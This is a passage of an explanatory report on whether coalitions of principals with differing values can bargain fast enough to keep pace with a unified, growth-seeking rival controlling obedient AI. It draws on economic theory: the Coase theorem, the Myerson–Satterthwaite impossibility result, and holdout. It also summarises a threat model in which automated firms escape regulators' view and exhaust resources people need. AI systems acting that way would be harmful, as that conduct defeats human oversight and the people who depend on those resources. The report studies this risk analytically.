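# Bargaining delay among actors with different values, and what it costs against a fast-growing rival

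## The worry, its premises and the Coase theorem

Bargaining delay is the time between when several parties could gain by acting together and when they agree to do so. Strikes, lawsuits and treaty talks are familiar cases. One worry about advanced AI assumes that AI systems faithfully obey their owners, some of whom share a single goal, growth. Most people want many different things and have to agree on terms before they can pool what they own. If that takes long enough, the owners pursuing growth may hold most of the world's resources by the time everyone else agrees.

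A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system follows. Principals who want different things and pool their resources by agreement form a value-diverse coalition. The worry is about such a coalition facing a unified rival, a bloc whose members share one goal and so have little to bargain over.

### Ninety-nine per cent against one

In an early version of the problem, the rival was AI itself. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a world where unaligned AI (AI with goals that people do not share) controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. These starting shares alone do not imply that humans will direct about 99% of the long-run future, since a small group with a better strategy could outgrow a large one.

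Christiano took the missing step from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, a short mathematical post. Taylor models the contest as a game in which the players' shares are never negative and always add up to one. The rules treat all players alike, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Suppose the rival is one of a hundred players, and each of the other 99 plays the rival's strategy, choosing independently of the rest. By symmetry, every player has the same expected share, so the rival expects 1% and the majority 99%. More generally, a majority that can form *k* groups of the rival's size can hold the rival's expected share to at most 1/(*k* + 1).

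The guarantee is weaker when the majority does not divide evenly. In one example, five players each pick red or blue. Those who picked the more common colour pay $1 each, and those who picked the rarer colour split the money. Two allies who pick one colour each always beat the other three. Together they gain 50 cents if the three split two to one, and $3 if the three all pick the same colour. Rescaled into shares of a fixed total, the best result for the three-fifths majority is one half, which is the floor in Taylor's theorem. A majority of 99 against one leaves no remainder, so the problem disappears.

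The proof requires each of the 99 groups to act as a single body, to the same degree as the rival does, but it doesn't require the groups to agree with one another. A population that agrees on nothing as a whole may still contain blocs this unified. But 1% of the world's resources is a lot, and a bloc that large will usually include people who disagree about what the resources are for.

Taylor also pointed out that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location, so a group has to adapt the rival's moves to its own position, and Taylor found no obvious general method for doing so. The argument also requires the total to be fixed. The parties are no longer symmetric if one can credibly threaten to destroy part of what everyone is competing for, because a party that cares more about the damage cannot copy the threat.

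The argument applies to the real world only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that whatever strategy one group uses to gain influence, a similarly sized group with other values can copy it with similar success. Influence here means flexible influence, which is resources and power whose holders can decide later how to use them. When the writer Wei Dai objected to the word "assumption" in the comments, Christiano replied that he meant something granted for the sake of argument. Dai also noted that people conflate this claim with a stronger one, that a fair share of influence would lead to a good outcome. The worry about delay is an objection to the weaker claim.

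Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Several have little to do with bargaining. For example, it may be easier to build AI for goals whose achievement is easy to check, and humans have to stay alive and sane while they compete. This report's subject comes from the ninth, "short-term unity and coordination". Actors whose long-term goals are simple to state can agree on a common plan more easily than actors whose goals are hard to put into words, and while that advantage lasts they get more out of the same resources. Christiano thought this could be remedied, mainly by gaining influence jointly and deciding afterwards how to use it.

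### One owner and many loyal workers

Three months earlier, Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, had given a reason to think that the advantage of unity could be large. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Dai noted that big firms spread fixed costs over more output, and that monopolies in different industries can merge and sell to each other at cost, which allows trades that high prices would have prevented. Dai's explanation for why firms still stop growing at a certain size is that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, until it cancels the gains from scale.

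Dai thinks most of that cost comes from people wanting different things. Owners pay for monitoring and audits because employees have their own aims, and employees spend effort on looking good. People also withhold information. A monopolist who knew what each buyer would pay could charge each one a penny less, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers won't reveal the figure, because a truthful answer would raise their price, so the monopolist sets one price for all and loses some sales that would have benefited both sides. Copies of an AI that are all loyal to the same person have no such reason to hide anything, so they can ask each other and get honest answers. A company staffed by them would avoid these costs and could keep growing past the point where human companies stop.

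Dai then extended the argument from companies to countries. The eventual outcome in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* is a country that puts all its productive resources under one AGI, loyal to a leader or a small, tightly coordinated group, and out-competes countries unwilling to do the same.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, challenged Dai in the comments. In Shah's experience of large companies, people's aims matched the company's well enough, but its plan was too big and complicated for anyone to understand, a problem loyalty doesn't solve. Dai called such problems "coordination costs that are unrelated to value differences" and thought they were smaller than those caused by conflicting values, since a head office can let divisions run themselves and step in only where joint action is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are the larger part. Dai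 remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had remarked that coordination can be quite poor even when values match perfectly, and Dai could not find where Hanson had said what else matters.

Shah also asked what countries are supposed to be competing for, since a country with a less efficient economy does not vanish. Dai answered that it falls further and further behind in resources and bargaining power, until its wishes hardly count. This answer assumes that the disadvantage compounds and is permanent, which needs its own defence. Dai also cautioned that many Western intellectuals once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets.

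### The worry in five premises

Put together, Christiano's ninth failure and Dai's argument give the following case. It does not need AI to disobey anyone.

1. Principals with different values must combine their resources to keep up with the rival.
2. Their agreement comes slowly or fails.
3. The unified rival escapes this cost.
4. The rival's resources compound in the meantime.
5. The coalition cannot recover the share it has lost.

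The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. They are probably not independent. Very fast growth driven by AI would make the fourth more likely, and perhaps also the first, since large projects would then matter more.

Taylor's proof somewhat weakens the first premise. If blocs the size of the rival are enough, not all of humanity has to reach agreement, and the premise needs a further reason, such as returns to scale that continue well beyond the rival's present size. Dai's argument offers such a reason, but it also makes the first and third premises partly depend on each other, because the same economies of scale that give the rival an advantage from being unified put everyone else at a disadvantage if they stay apart.

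### Having the same kind of goal

The third premise can easily fail, though it seems the safest of the five, as an exchange between Christiano and the AI researcher Andrew Critch shows. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies automate their management, then their engineering, because those that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with each other, in digital currencies that regulators cannot follow. Each roughly aims to maximize production in its own sector. At first people get plenty of cheap goods, but eventually the web uses up the farmland, water and air they need.

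In the comments, Christiano asked why production-minded companies should outgrow people who also have obedient AI and invest. Christiano thought consumption could not be the reason, since people could enjoy rapidly rising living standards on a small fraction of what they start with. Christiano's best candidate was Dai's argument. If people who produce research have different values from those who use it, they may restrict access while they hold out for a better price, and a community that shares its research freely will pull ahead. Critch agreed that something like this was an important part of the explanation.

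Christiano then argued that it does not fit the story. The companies in the web compete. A monopoly among them would charge the others whatever price earned it most, as monopolies do now, and would share its infrastructure only after striking a deal. If American and Chinese firms both made widgets, an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors for free would do worse than one that sold them, and competition would drive it out of business. So Christiano saw no reason why the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries do.

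Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the resources of two firms. If each firm maximises its own profit, they have the same kind of goal but different goals, because the first cares about *x*₁ and the second about *x*₂. Members of a unified rival all care about the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. Suppose the first firm has a technique that would cost it 1 to hand over and would earn the second firm 3. If both firms belonged to a unified rival, the first would hand the technique over at once, because the sum would rise by 2. If each maximises its own profit, the first wants a payment between 1 and 3, and they have to haggle over the figure, each with a motive to misstate what the technique is worth.

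Critch replied that heavily automated companies make deals faster and more inventively, so two monopolies could quickly agree to lower their prices to each other if both gained. That may well be true, but people with varied values could have the same negotiating advantage if their own AI systems negotiated for them. Christiano asked for a concrete example of cooperation that only production-minded firms could manage, and the exchange ended without one. The third premise therefore holds most clearly for a single owner with many loyal AI workers. It can hold for several owners only if they do not mind whose resources grow, which is not true of a loose bloc of ambitious companies or states.

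A second qualification, from experiments with current AI agents, is that agents built alike can still fail to coordinate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents, all running on a GPT model, choose between two roads. Adding one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip made them crowd one road and leave the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents on one model could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on the model Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when every agent's prompt contained the same number, and 7.25 when each agent was given a different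 number.

These failures are real, but nine different numbers fixed the one in the second experiment, and a single owner can assign those without asking anyone. The failures reduce the rival's advantage but don't remove its source. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides more direct evidence on Dai's claim. It compared one agent serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The single agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not. As teams grew, fewer of their members did anything.

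Simple changes closed much of that gap. Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own and an instruction to rank the jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the single agent. In a clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, firmer standing instructions raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. So separate loyalties need not hurt performance much once the agents share a ranking of what matters. In these tests the experimenters supplied the instruction to rank by value, and the users' requests left room for obvious compromises. Principals who disagree about what resources are for have no such ranking to give a lead, because they would be bargaining over the ranking itself.

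### The Coase theorem

The Coase theorem, one of the best-known claims in economics, counts against the second premise, that agreement is slow or fails. It holds that parties with clear rights, full information, and costless bargaining and enforcement will reach an efficient agreement. An agreement is efficient if no change to it could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The idea comes from Ronald Coase's 1960 essay "The Problem of Social Cost", and George Stigler first stated it formally in 1966.

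Coase's own example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Sebastian Galiani adds numbers to it in *AI at Your Side*. Each steer sells for $300 and tramples $100 worth of crops. The fourth steer costs $250 to raise and the fifth costs $300, so the fourth earns the rancher $50 and the fifth earns nothing. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, neither is worth keeping, and the herd stops at three. If the law lets the cattle roam, the rancher has no reason to keep fewer than five unless the farmer pays for a smaller herd. The last two steers cost the farmer $200 and earn the rancher only $50, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off, and the herd still ends up at three.

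The agreement is worth $150 to the two parties together. The theorem predicts that they will collect this sum, but not how they will divide it. Payments of $60 and $190 are equally efficient, but each party would be $130 better off with one than with the other. Most of what can delay a bargain comes from this conflict over how to divide the gain.

Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, separate two claims that writers often run together. One is that the result will be efficient whoever holds the rights at the start. The other, which only some versions include, is that the result will be the same whoever holds them. The second fails more easily, because rights are a form of wealth and wealth changes what people want. The worry about delay concerns only the first. Its conditions are these:

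- Rights are clear, so everyone knows what each party may do if there is no deal. For the coalition this means settled ownership of computing power, land and money.
- The parties know each other's values and costs, or have nothing to gain by hiding their own.
- Bargaining costs nothing. Finding partners, drafting terms and waiting are all free.
- Someone enforces the agreement at no cost. Between states there is often no court that can.
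- No law forbids the trade, and the parties take a bargain that benefits them all when they see one.

Compounding growth by a rival directly undermines the third condition. The theorem describes the outcome of bargaining without accounting for how long it takes. A coalition that takes ten years to reach a perfect agreement meets the condition only if it loses nothing by the delay.

Economists dispute how much the theorem can then explain. Some count every obstacle to a deal, including ignorance of the other side's values, as a transaction cost. On that reading the theorem cannot fail, and Medema and Zerbe accept that it may then be a tautology. Coase compared studying a world without such costs to telling the future from the entrails of a goose. Other economists treat strategy separately from transaction costs and are more pessimistic. Robert Cooter contrasted the Coase theorem with a "Hobbes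 Theorem", which holds that even when nothing hinders communication the parties may never agree on how to split the gain, because they can also threaten each other easily. Cooter thought the truth lay between the two, with parties realising gains from trade more often than not. Later work formalised the problem of not knowing the other side's values in impossibility theorems, which show that under some conditions no procedure can guarantee an efficient deal.

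Laboratory evidence favours Coase, at least for small bargains. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, with various colleagues, ran well over 500 experiments in which one person, the controller, could choose alone among outcomes that paid the two sides (5, 0), (4, 4) or (0, 5) dollars. Without a deal, the controller would take the $5. But the middle outcome was worth $8 in total, so the other person could offer the controller part of the extra and leave both better off. The groups reached this efficient outcome 92% of the time, and 90% of the time even with imperfect information. In bargains among twenty people the rate was 100%, because the nineteen who faced the controller chose representatives. These were students playing for a few dollars, with a definite right to trade and no rival growing while they bargained. The results are good evidence that people take obvious gains, but they cannot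 show how the same people would behave with a large part of the future at stake and the rules of the bargain themselves in dispute. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson also objected that people first have to choose to take part in the bargaining.

### What different values do to a bargain

Differences in values often make a trade worthwhile, so a larger difference does not necessarily make agreement harder. Suppose two principals each own half of the world's wilderness and half of its computing power. The first places nine-tenths of all value on wilderness and one-tenth on computing power, and the second does the reverse. Each now has half of what it wants. If they swap so that the first holds all the wilderness and the second all the computing power, each has nine-tenths of what it wants. If they had valued the two goods in the same proportions, they would have had nothing to gain by trading.

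Moral aims can work the same way. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty relief. Neither would have done this alone, and both are much better off by their own values. Krzysztof Pelc's *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) argues that even supporters and opponents of abortion can find arrangements that benefit both sides. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, applies the same reasoning to a struggle for power between deep ecologists and animal welfarists.

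Such trades aren't available when two parties care about the same thing and want opposite outcomes. If one side's gain on that question equals the other's loss, they have no joint gain to divide. They can still trade on side issues, as in Pelc's examples, but only if each has something else the other wants enough to make a deal.

A second limit is that people are unwilling to sell some things. In the studies that Medema and Zerbe collect, people surveyed about environmental goods demand between two and nineteen times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it, and the gap widens as substitutes become scarcer. In Galiani's figures, the rancher needs $50 to part with the last two steers and the farmer will pay up to $200, which leaves $150 of room for agreement. If the rancher came to see the full herd as a birthright and asked for twice as much, that room would shrink to $100,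 and at four times as much it would disappear.

Critics of the early experiments raised a similar point, that people refuse to put a price on affronts to their dignity. Don Coursey, Hoffman and Spitzer tested this with a physically unpleasant harm. The "victim" might have to hold a foul-tasting liquid in the mouth for twenty seconds. The pairs still reached the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials, and victims with the right to refuse sold it in 16 of 18, for about $9 on average. So people do sell some things that look unsaleable, but a brief bad taste is a weak stand-in for a religious duty or the fate of a species, and the principals in a large coalition would differ most on matters like those.

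Wide differences in values also create openings for threats, because someone who knows what another party finds abhorrent can threaten to bring it about unless they get something in return. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, ask whether trade among people with different values could lead to a very good future. They find this plausible but see extortion as the main danger, since threats that destroy value could cancel or reverse the gains from trade. For the second premise, then, how much the values in a coalition conflict matters more than how many there are. A thousand principals with separate priorities may have many possible trades in which each gives up little, while two who want opposite things from the same stretch of land, and will not sell, may have none.

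## Private information: why some good agreements cannot be guaranteed

Private information is anything a party knows about its own values, costs or strength that others cannot check. Most bargains do not meet the Coase theorem's condition on information, because the parties gain by hiding what a deal is worth to them.

Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, give the example of a seller who would accept anything above $48 and a buyer who would pay anything up to $52. If both know this, a mediator can propose $50 and they trade. Now suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's minimum lies between $25 and $55, and the seller knows only that the buyer's maximum lies between $45 and $75. The buyer may sensibly hold out for less than $50 and the seller for more, because this would get each of them a better price against most opponents.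 But if both hold out, they don't trade, and they lose the $4 gain they could have shared.

A better procedure, such as sealed offers or an arbitrator, might have saved this trade. But the main result of *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) is that no procedure can save every worthwhile trade.

### One buyer and one seller

In the model, a seller owns one indivisible object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but only the range and likelihood of the other's possible values. The two values are independent, so neither party can learn anything about the other's value from its own. Every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. An extra dollar matters equally to each party however much they have, so both are neutral towards risk.

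Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then have all four of these properties:

- Truthful reporting: each party does best by stating its real value, if it expects the other to do the same.
- Voluntary participation: no party, knowing its own value, expects to end up worse off than if it had refused to take part.
- No outside subsidy: whatever the seller receives comes from the buyer.
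- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

The first property rules out no outcomes, even though real bargainers bluff, because of what economists call the revelation principle. Suppose both parties play their best strategies in a bargaining game with any number of bluffs and deadlines. A referee could instead ask each party for its real value and then play that party's strategy on its behalf. Lying to the referee would mean abandoning its own best strategy, so neither party would do it. An honest procedure can therefore produce any outcome that bluffing can. If no honest procedure is efficient, then no procedure is, including one that AI negotiators run at great speed.

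The theorem holds only when the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any price in between works every time. The theorem may also not hold when only a few values are possible. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces a trade in the one case where trade is worthwhile. If there is even a small chance of every value in between, the theorem holds again.

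To see the size of the loss in a simple case, suppose the seller's value *c* and the buyer's value *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile half the time, and in those cases *v* exceeds *c* by 1/3 on average, so efficient trade would yield expected gains of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

The best feasible procedure trades only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gap in those trades is 1/2, so the expected gains are 9/64, about 84% of what efficient trade would yield. The loss is only 16% even though seven of every sixteen worthwhile trades fail, because those trades have the least to gain.

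An ordinary procedure reaches this limit. Each party writes down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found strategies for this game that are best replies to each other. The seller asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. With *c* = 0.4 and *v* = 0.6, the seller asks for 0.517 and the buyer offers 0.483, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. Neither made a mistake, because the same exaggeration earns a better price whenever the gap between *c* and *v* is wide enough for them to trade.

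### Why honesty needs a subsidy

Suppose a mediator asks both parties for their values and promises to arrange a trade whenever the buyer's value *v* is above the seller's cost *c*. If the buyer's price rises with the buyer's report, the buyer will understate *v*. To prevent this, the mediator has to charge the buyer the lowest value they could have reported and still got the object, which is *c*. By the same reasoning, the mediator has to pay the seller the highest cost they could have reported and still sold the object, which is *v*. With *c* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.7, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.7, so the mediator is 0.4 short.

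In every trade, that shortfall equals the whole gain. The average subsidy is therefore 1/6, as large as the total gains it makes possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

The mediator could try to recover the money by charging each party an entry fee of 1/12. But a buyer with value *v* expects to gain only *v*²/2 from taking part, so buyers with values below about 0.41 would stay away, as would sellers with costs above about 0.59. An efficient procedure can therefore cover its own costs only by charging some people more than they expect to gain from it.

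The 84% figure depends on the uniform distribution. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, settled the long-open question of how low the figure can go in two-party bargaining. The best procedure keeps at least half of the efficient gains whatever the distributions, and for some distributions it can keep no more than half. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the same guarantee to a general class of two-sided markets.

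Finding the best procedure requires knowing the distributions exactly, but simple rules do reasonably well without that knowledge. McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007) shows that a fixed price can secure at least half the gains from trade if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 yields gains of 1/8, or 75% of the maximum.

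So if everyone outside the unified rival belonged to one of two blocs, and each bloc could act as a single party, private information would usually make them lose a moderate share of what they could gain together.

### When everyone has to consent

The result is far worse with many parties. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, in which each party privately knows how much it values a yes. If the values are independent, then under mild conditions the probability of reaching an efficient yes goes to zero as the number of parties grows. This happens even in one of the paper's examples where everyone knows from the start that a yes is efficient.

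Suppose a group is considering a joint project that costs 0.4 per head, and each member's value for it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is 0.5, so a large group almost always gains by going ahead. The members have to cover the cost among themselves, and any of them can refuse.

A member who values the project at 0.9 might report 0.5, hoping to pay less. If the others are honest and the group goes ahead whenever the reported values cover the cost, the lie changes the decision only when the others' total is high enough for the project to pass with a report of 0.9 but not with 0.5. With one other member, the chance of that is 30%. In a group of twenty it is about 3%, and in a group of a hundred it is about 1 in 10,000. Xi and Xie (2021) point out in *Strength in Numbers* that it is hard to get people to pay more when their report is unlikely to affect the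 decision and nobody can be excluded from the result.

The group can still obtain honest reports, but only by undercharging the members who value the project most. If the group makes the project slightly more likely to go ahead when a member reports *v*, it can charge that member *v* per unit of extra chance. But everyone with a higher value could have reported *v* too, so the group must give all of them an equal discount. A fraction 1 − *v* of members have higher values, so the group collects a net *v* − (1 − *v*) = 2*v* − 1 per unit of extra chance, which economists call the member's virtual value.

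The group can pay for the project only if virtual values average at least 0.4 in the cases where it goes ahead. Real values must then average at least 0.7 in those cases, although they average only 0.5 over all cases. The group does best by going ahead only when its average value is above a threshold, which is 0.55 for two members, 0.64 for five and 0.68 for twenty. Large groups rarely have an average that high, because high and low values cancel out.

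| Members | Chance that going ahead is efficient | Highest feasible chance of agreement | Share of possible gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 40.5% | 85% |
| 3 | 72% | 29% | 67% |
| 5 | 78% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With two members, the loss is about as large as in the buyer-and-seller case. With twenty, almost all the gain is lost, and the guarantee of one half for two-sided markets does not apply. If the project is cheaper, the same problem appears in larger groups. At a cost of 0.1 per member, a fifth of the project's average value to each, twenty members can agree about half the time, but a hundred can agree only about one time in ten.

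These probabilities cover all the groups that might have formed, under a strict standard of voluntary participation. They don't imply that a particular group will fail, and people sometimes reveal more than their narrow interest requires. Hoffman and Spitzer's twenty-person bargains, which were for small sums, all succeeded. The models also treat a missed agreement as final, but real parties can try again later, so part of the loss is delay.

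### What the project costs and who could deny wanting it

Xi and Xie found that a large group's chance of carrying out a project depends on whether the total cost grows faster or slower than the square root of the number of members. If it grows more slowly, a simple procedure can make the project nearly certain. If it grows faster, the probability that the project goes ahead falls towards zero under any procedure. This is because the most a group can collect from honest, willing members grows only with the square root of its size. If members' values are uniformly distributed, a hundred members can raise about 2.3 on average towards something worth 50 to them in total, and ten thousand can raise about 23 towards something worth 5,000.

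Some of what a value-diverse coalition needs is on the favourable side of this line, such as a piece of safety research or a software defence, which costs about the same however many principals use it. Pooling resources is on the unfavourable side, because each additional principal has to give up computing power, money or freedom of action, so the total sacrifice grows in proportion to the membership.

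The bad result rests on the assumption that the organiser knows the distribution of values. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, drops that assumption and studies an organiser who prepares for unfavourable cases first. In an auction, this caution leads to an efficient outcome. But a cautious profit-seeking firm that offers a public good at a constant cost per head provides it, in a large group, only when nearly everyone values it highly. This suggests that the difference between private sales and collective decisions does not depend on knowing the distribution, though the comparison with a coalition is loose because the firm wants profit rather than the group's welfare.

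The example above assumes that some members might care almost nothing about the project. If everyone knew that each member valued it at more than 0.4, the group could charge each of them 0.4 and all would accept. A known minimum like this could help against a dangerous rival. If being left behind would plainly be terrible for every principal, none could credibly claim to be indifferent, and the group could set an equal contribution below the smallest plausible loss without any private information. This helps less if some principals are fairly content with the rival's growth or could pretend to be, and a group with different values will probably include a few of each.

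### Markets

In ordinary markets, adding traders reduces the share of possible gains lost to private information. Gresik and Satterthwaite studied buyers and sellers who each want to trade one unit of a good, with independent private values. Under the best trading rules, the lost share falls almost as fast as the inverse square of the market's size. In a market *τ* times its starting size, it is at most proportional to (ln *τ*)/*τ*². Growing from 10 to 100 times the starting size reduces this bound fiftyfold.

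A single report has little influence in either a large market or a large group making a collective decision, but people have more to gain in the group by understating how much they value the outcome. A member who does so pays less and still gets the project, whereas a buyer who offers too little in a market hardly moves the price and loses the good to another buyer.

Gresik and Satterthwaite warn that their best rules, unlike those of any real market, change with the distribution of values. They conjectured that a sealed-bid double auction, in which buyers and sellers submit prices and one price clears the market, would do about as well. Satterthwaite and Steven Williams soon confirmed this for one version of the auction.

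This weakens the worry about delay in one large area. Without any general agreement, principals can buy computing power, energy and land from many sellers, and someone who cares about wilderness can trade for it with anyone who does not. But a market can't supply anything that has to be the same for everyone, such as a common policy towards the rival or a limit that all must observe. The case for the worry depends on how much of keeping up with the rival requires such common policies and limits.

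Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, show that fully efficient trade is also possible when each of two parties owns one of two assets that are worth more as a pair. One principal might own a data centre and another the power plant beside it. Each would pay more to complete the pair than the other would need to be paid for a single asset, and that surplus can fund the payments needed for both to reveal their values honestly. But the efficient outcome gives both assets to one party, and neither knows beforehand which. Principals with conflicting aims may not accept that, though joint ownership may suit them better. If the two assets are substitutes and each party owns one, fully efficient trade is again impossible.

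Bargaining over many issues at once can also help. Figueroa and Skreta mention earlier work, by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein among others, that links a large number of independent decisions. If a party must label half of a hundred issues important and the other half unimportant, it cannot exaggerate the importance of every issue, and it does best to label as important the ones it cares about most. A value-diverse coalition may well have that many issues to settle, but the method does little for a principal who cares about one issue more than all the rest.

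### Correlated values and lotteries

The theorems assume that knowing one party's value does not help predict another's. If values are correlated, an organiser can check each party's report against the others'.

Suppose two parties each have a high or a low value, and the values match 80% of the time. The organiser attaches a side bet to each report: a party wins $1 if the other's report matches its own and loses $4 otherwise. An honest party breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A party that has a high value but reports a low one matches only 20% of the time and loses $3 on average. If the bets are large enough, no party gains by lying, and honest parties still break even on average. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed this idea for auctions. Xi and Xie note that Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov later showed it can make collective decisions efficient too.

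The bets work only if the organiser has the odds right. If the values really match 70% of the time, an honest party loses 50 cents for every dollar it stands to win, so it has good reason to refuse. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) calls such schemes generally fragile because they depend on the organiser's exact knowledge.

They are poorly suited to principals with different values. The principals' estimates of what a chip factory will earn may be correlated, because they depend on the same facts. But one principal's concern for animals or for a holy site reveals little about what another principal wants. Nobody has a record of earlier bargains of this kind to estimate the odds from, either.

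The other assumption one can relax concerns money and risk. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently by lottery if the object's value depends on how rich its owner is. In their example, each party values its money more if it owns the object, and only that party knows by what proportion. If the seller has $30 and the buyer has $10, they hold a lottery in which the winner takes the object and all $40, and the seller wins with probability 3/4.

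Suppose the seller has 30 in money, the buyer has 10, and owning the object makes either party's money worth 50% more to them. The seller has 30 × 1.5 = 45 without the lottery and an expected 3/4 × 40 × 1.5 = 45 with it. The buyer goes from 10 to an expected 1/4 × 40 × 1.5 = 15. Neither can gain by lying, because the chances depend only on how much money each party has, which is public. The outcome is efficient because money is worth most to whoever has the object, so total value is highest when one party holds both.

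The general result does not require the loser to give up everything. It covers cases in which private information has a limited effect on what the parties want. In a later version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia (2023) find that realistic levels of risk aversion allow efficient trade even when each party knows much that the other cannot verify.

This is an exception to the 1983 theorem, but it is less useful to a coalition than it seems because it covers only two parties and one object. It also depends on how much the parties value each additional unit of what they want. A principal who values the millionth unit as much as the first is close to the risk-neutral trader for whom the impossibility holds. Even a principal who is risk-averse in the relevant sense might refuse a lottery that could lead to an outcome it considers intolerable.

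### Subsidy and compulsion

An outside sponsor could pay the parties to report their values honestly. In the buyer-and-seller example, the sponsor would have to pay as much as the trade is worth. A large group would cost the sponsor even more. If the group of twenty always went ahead, no member's report would affect the decision, so everyone could report zero, and the sponsor would have to pay for the whole project. A coalition of most of the world has few potential sponsors outside it, and the rival is the richest of them.

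A broker who wants a profit makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the most profitable rule for a broker when the buyer and seller can trade no other way. In the uniform case, that rule allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which halves the gains from trade. A company that charged principals for access to the only trusted negotiating platform would have the same incentive to block some worthwhile agreements.

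The remaining option is to give up voluntary participation. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already shown that honest, efficient bargaining needs no subsidy if the parties cannot walk away after learning their own values. The entry fee of 1/12 then works, because buyers and sellers who would lose by it still have to pay. Parties might accept such a rule before knowing what they would want, since they gain on average, but principals with settled moral or religious commitments already know what they want.

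Majority voting is the usual form of compulsion. Suppose the members in the earlier example vote on whether everyone should pay 0.4 for the project. On average, 60% of members value the project at more than 0.4 and vote yes. In a group of a hundred, the vote passes about 97% of the time, whereas unanimous agreement would almost never succeed. When the vote passes, the members who voted no pay 0.4 for a project worth 0.2 to them on average.

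Xu, Zhang and Conitzer (2023), in *Non-Excludable Bilateral Trade Between Groups*, find a similar result for trade between two groups, such as one football club buying the use of another's pitch. If buyers on average value the item more than sellers do, a vote at a price fixed in advance captures nearly all the possible gains once the groups are large. They require the trade to benefit each group as a whole, but not every member.

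A state can impose such a result on its citizens, and members of a club can resign. No authority can impose it on states, and their losses may be much larger than a raised membership fee. A principal who regards the agreed use of the pooled resources as a grave wrong might demand an enormous payment to accept it, or refuse any payment. Yet a coalition that gives every such principal a veto is again requiring unanimity, under which twenty members agree to a worthwhile project about one time in five hundred.

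## Holdout: when one refusal can block the agreement

Groups that need everyone's consent can fail to reach an agreement because members hide what it is worth to them, but they can also fail when nobody hides anything. One cause is holdout, which means withholding necessary consent to get a larger share.

Holdout differs from free riding, which is staying out of an agreement while enjoying what it produces. Suppose a town wants to build a road across two farms. A farmer who wants the road but refuses to sell until the price doubles is holding out for more of the gain, and can do so only because the road can't be built without the land. A shopkeeper who won't help pay for the road, because customers will use it anyway, is free riding. This works only if the road gets built without the shopkeeper's contribution. So a coalition that depends less on any one member is safer from holdout, but its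 members find it easier to free ride.

### Why the last to sign can ask for more

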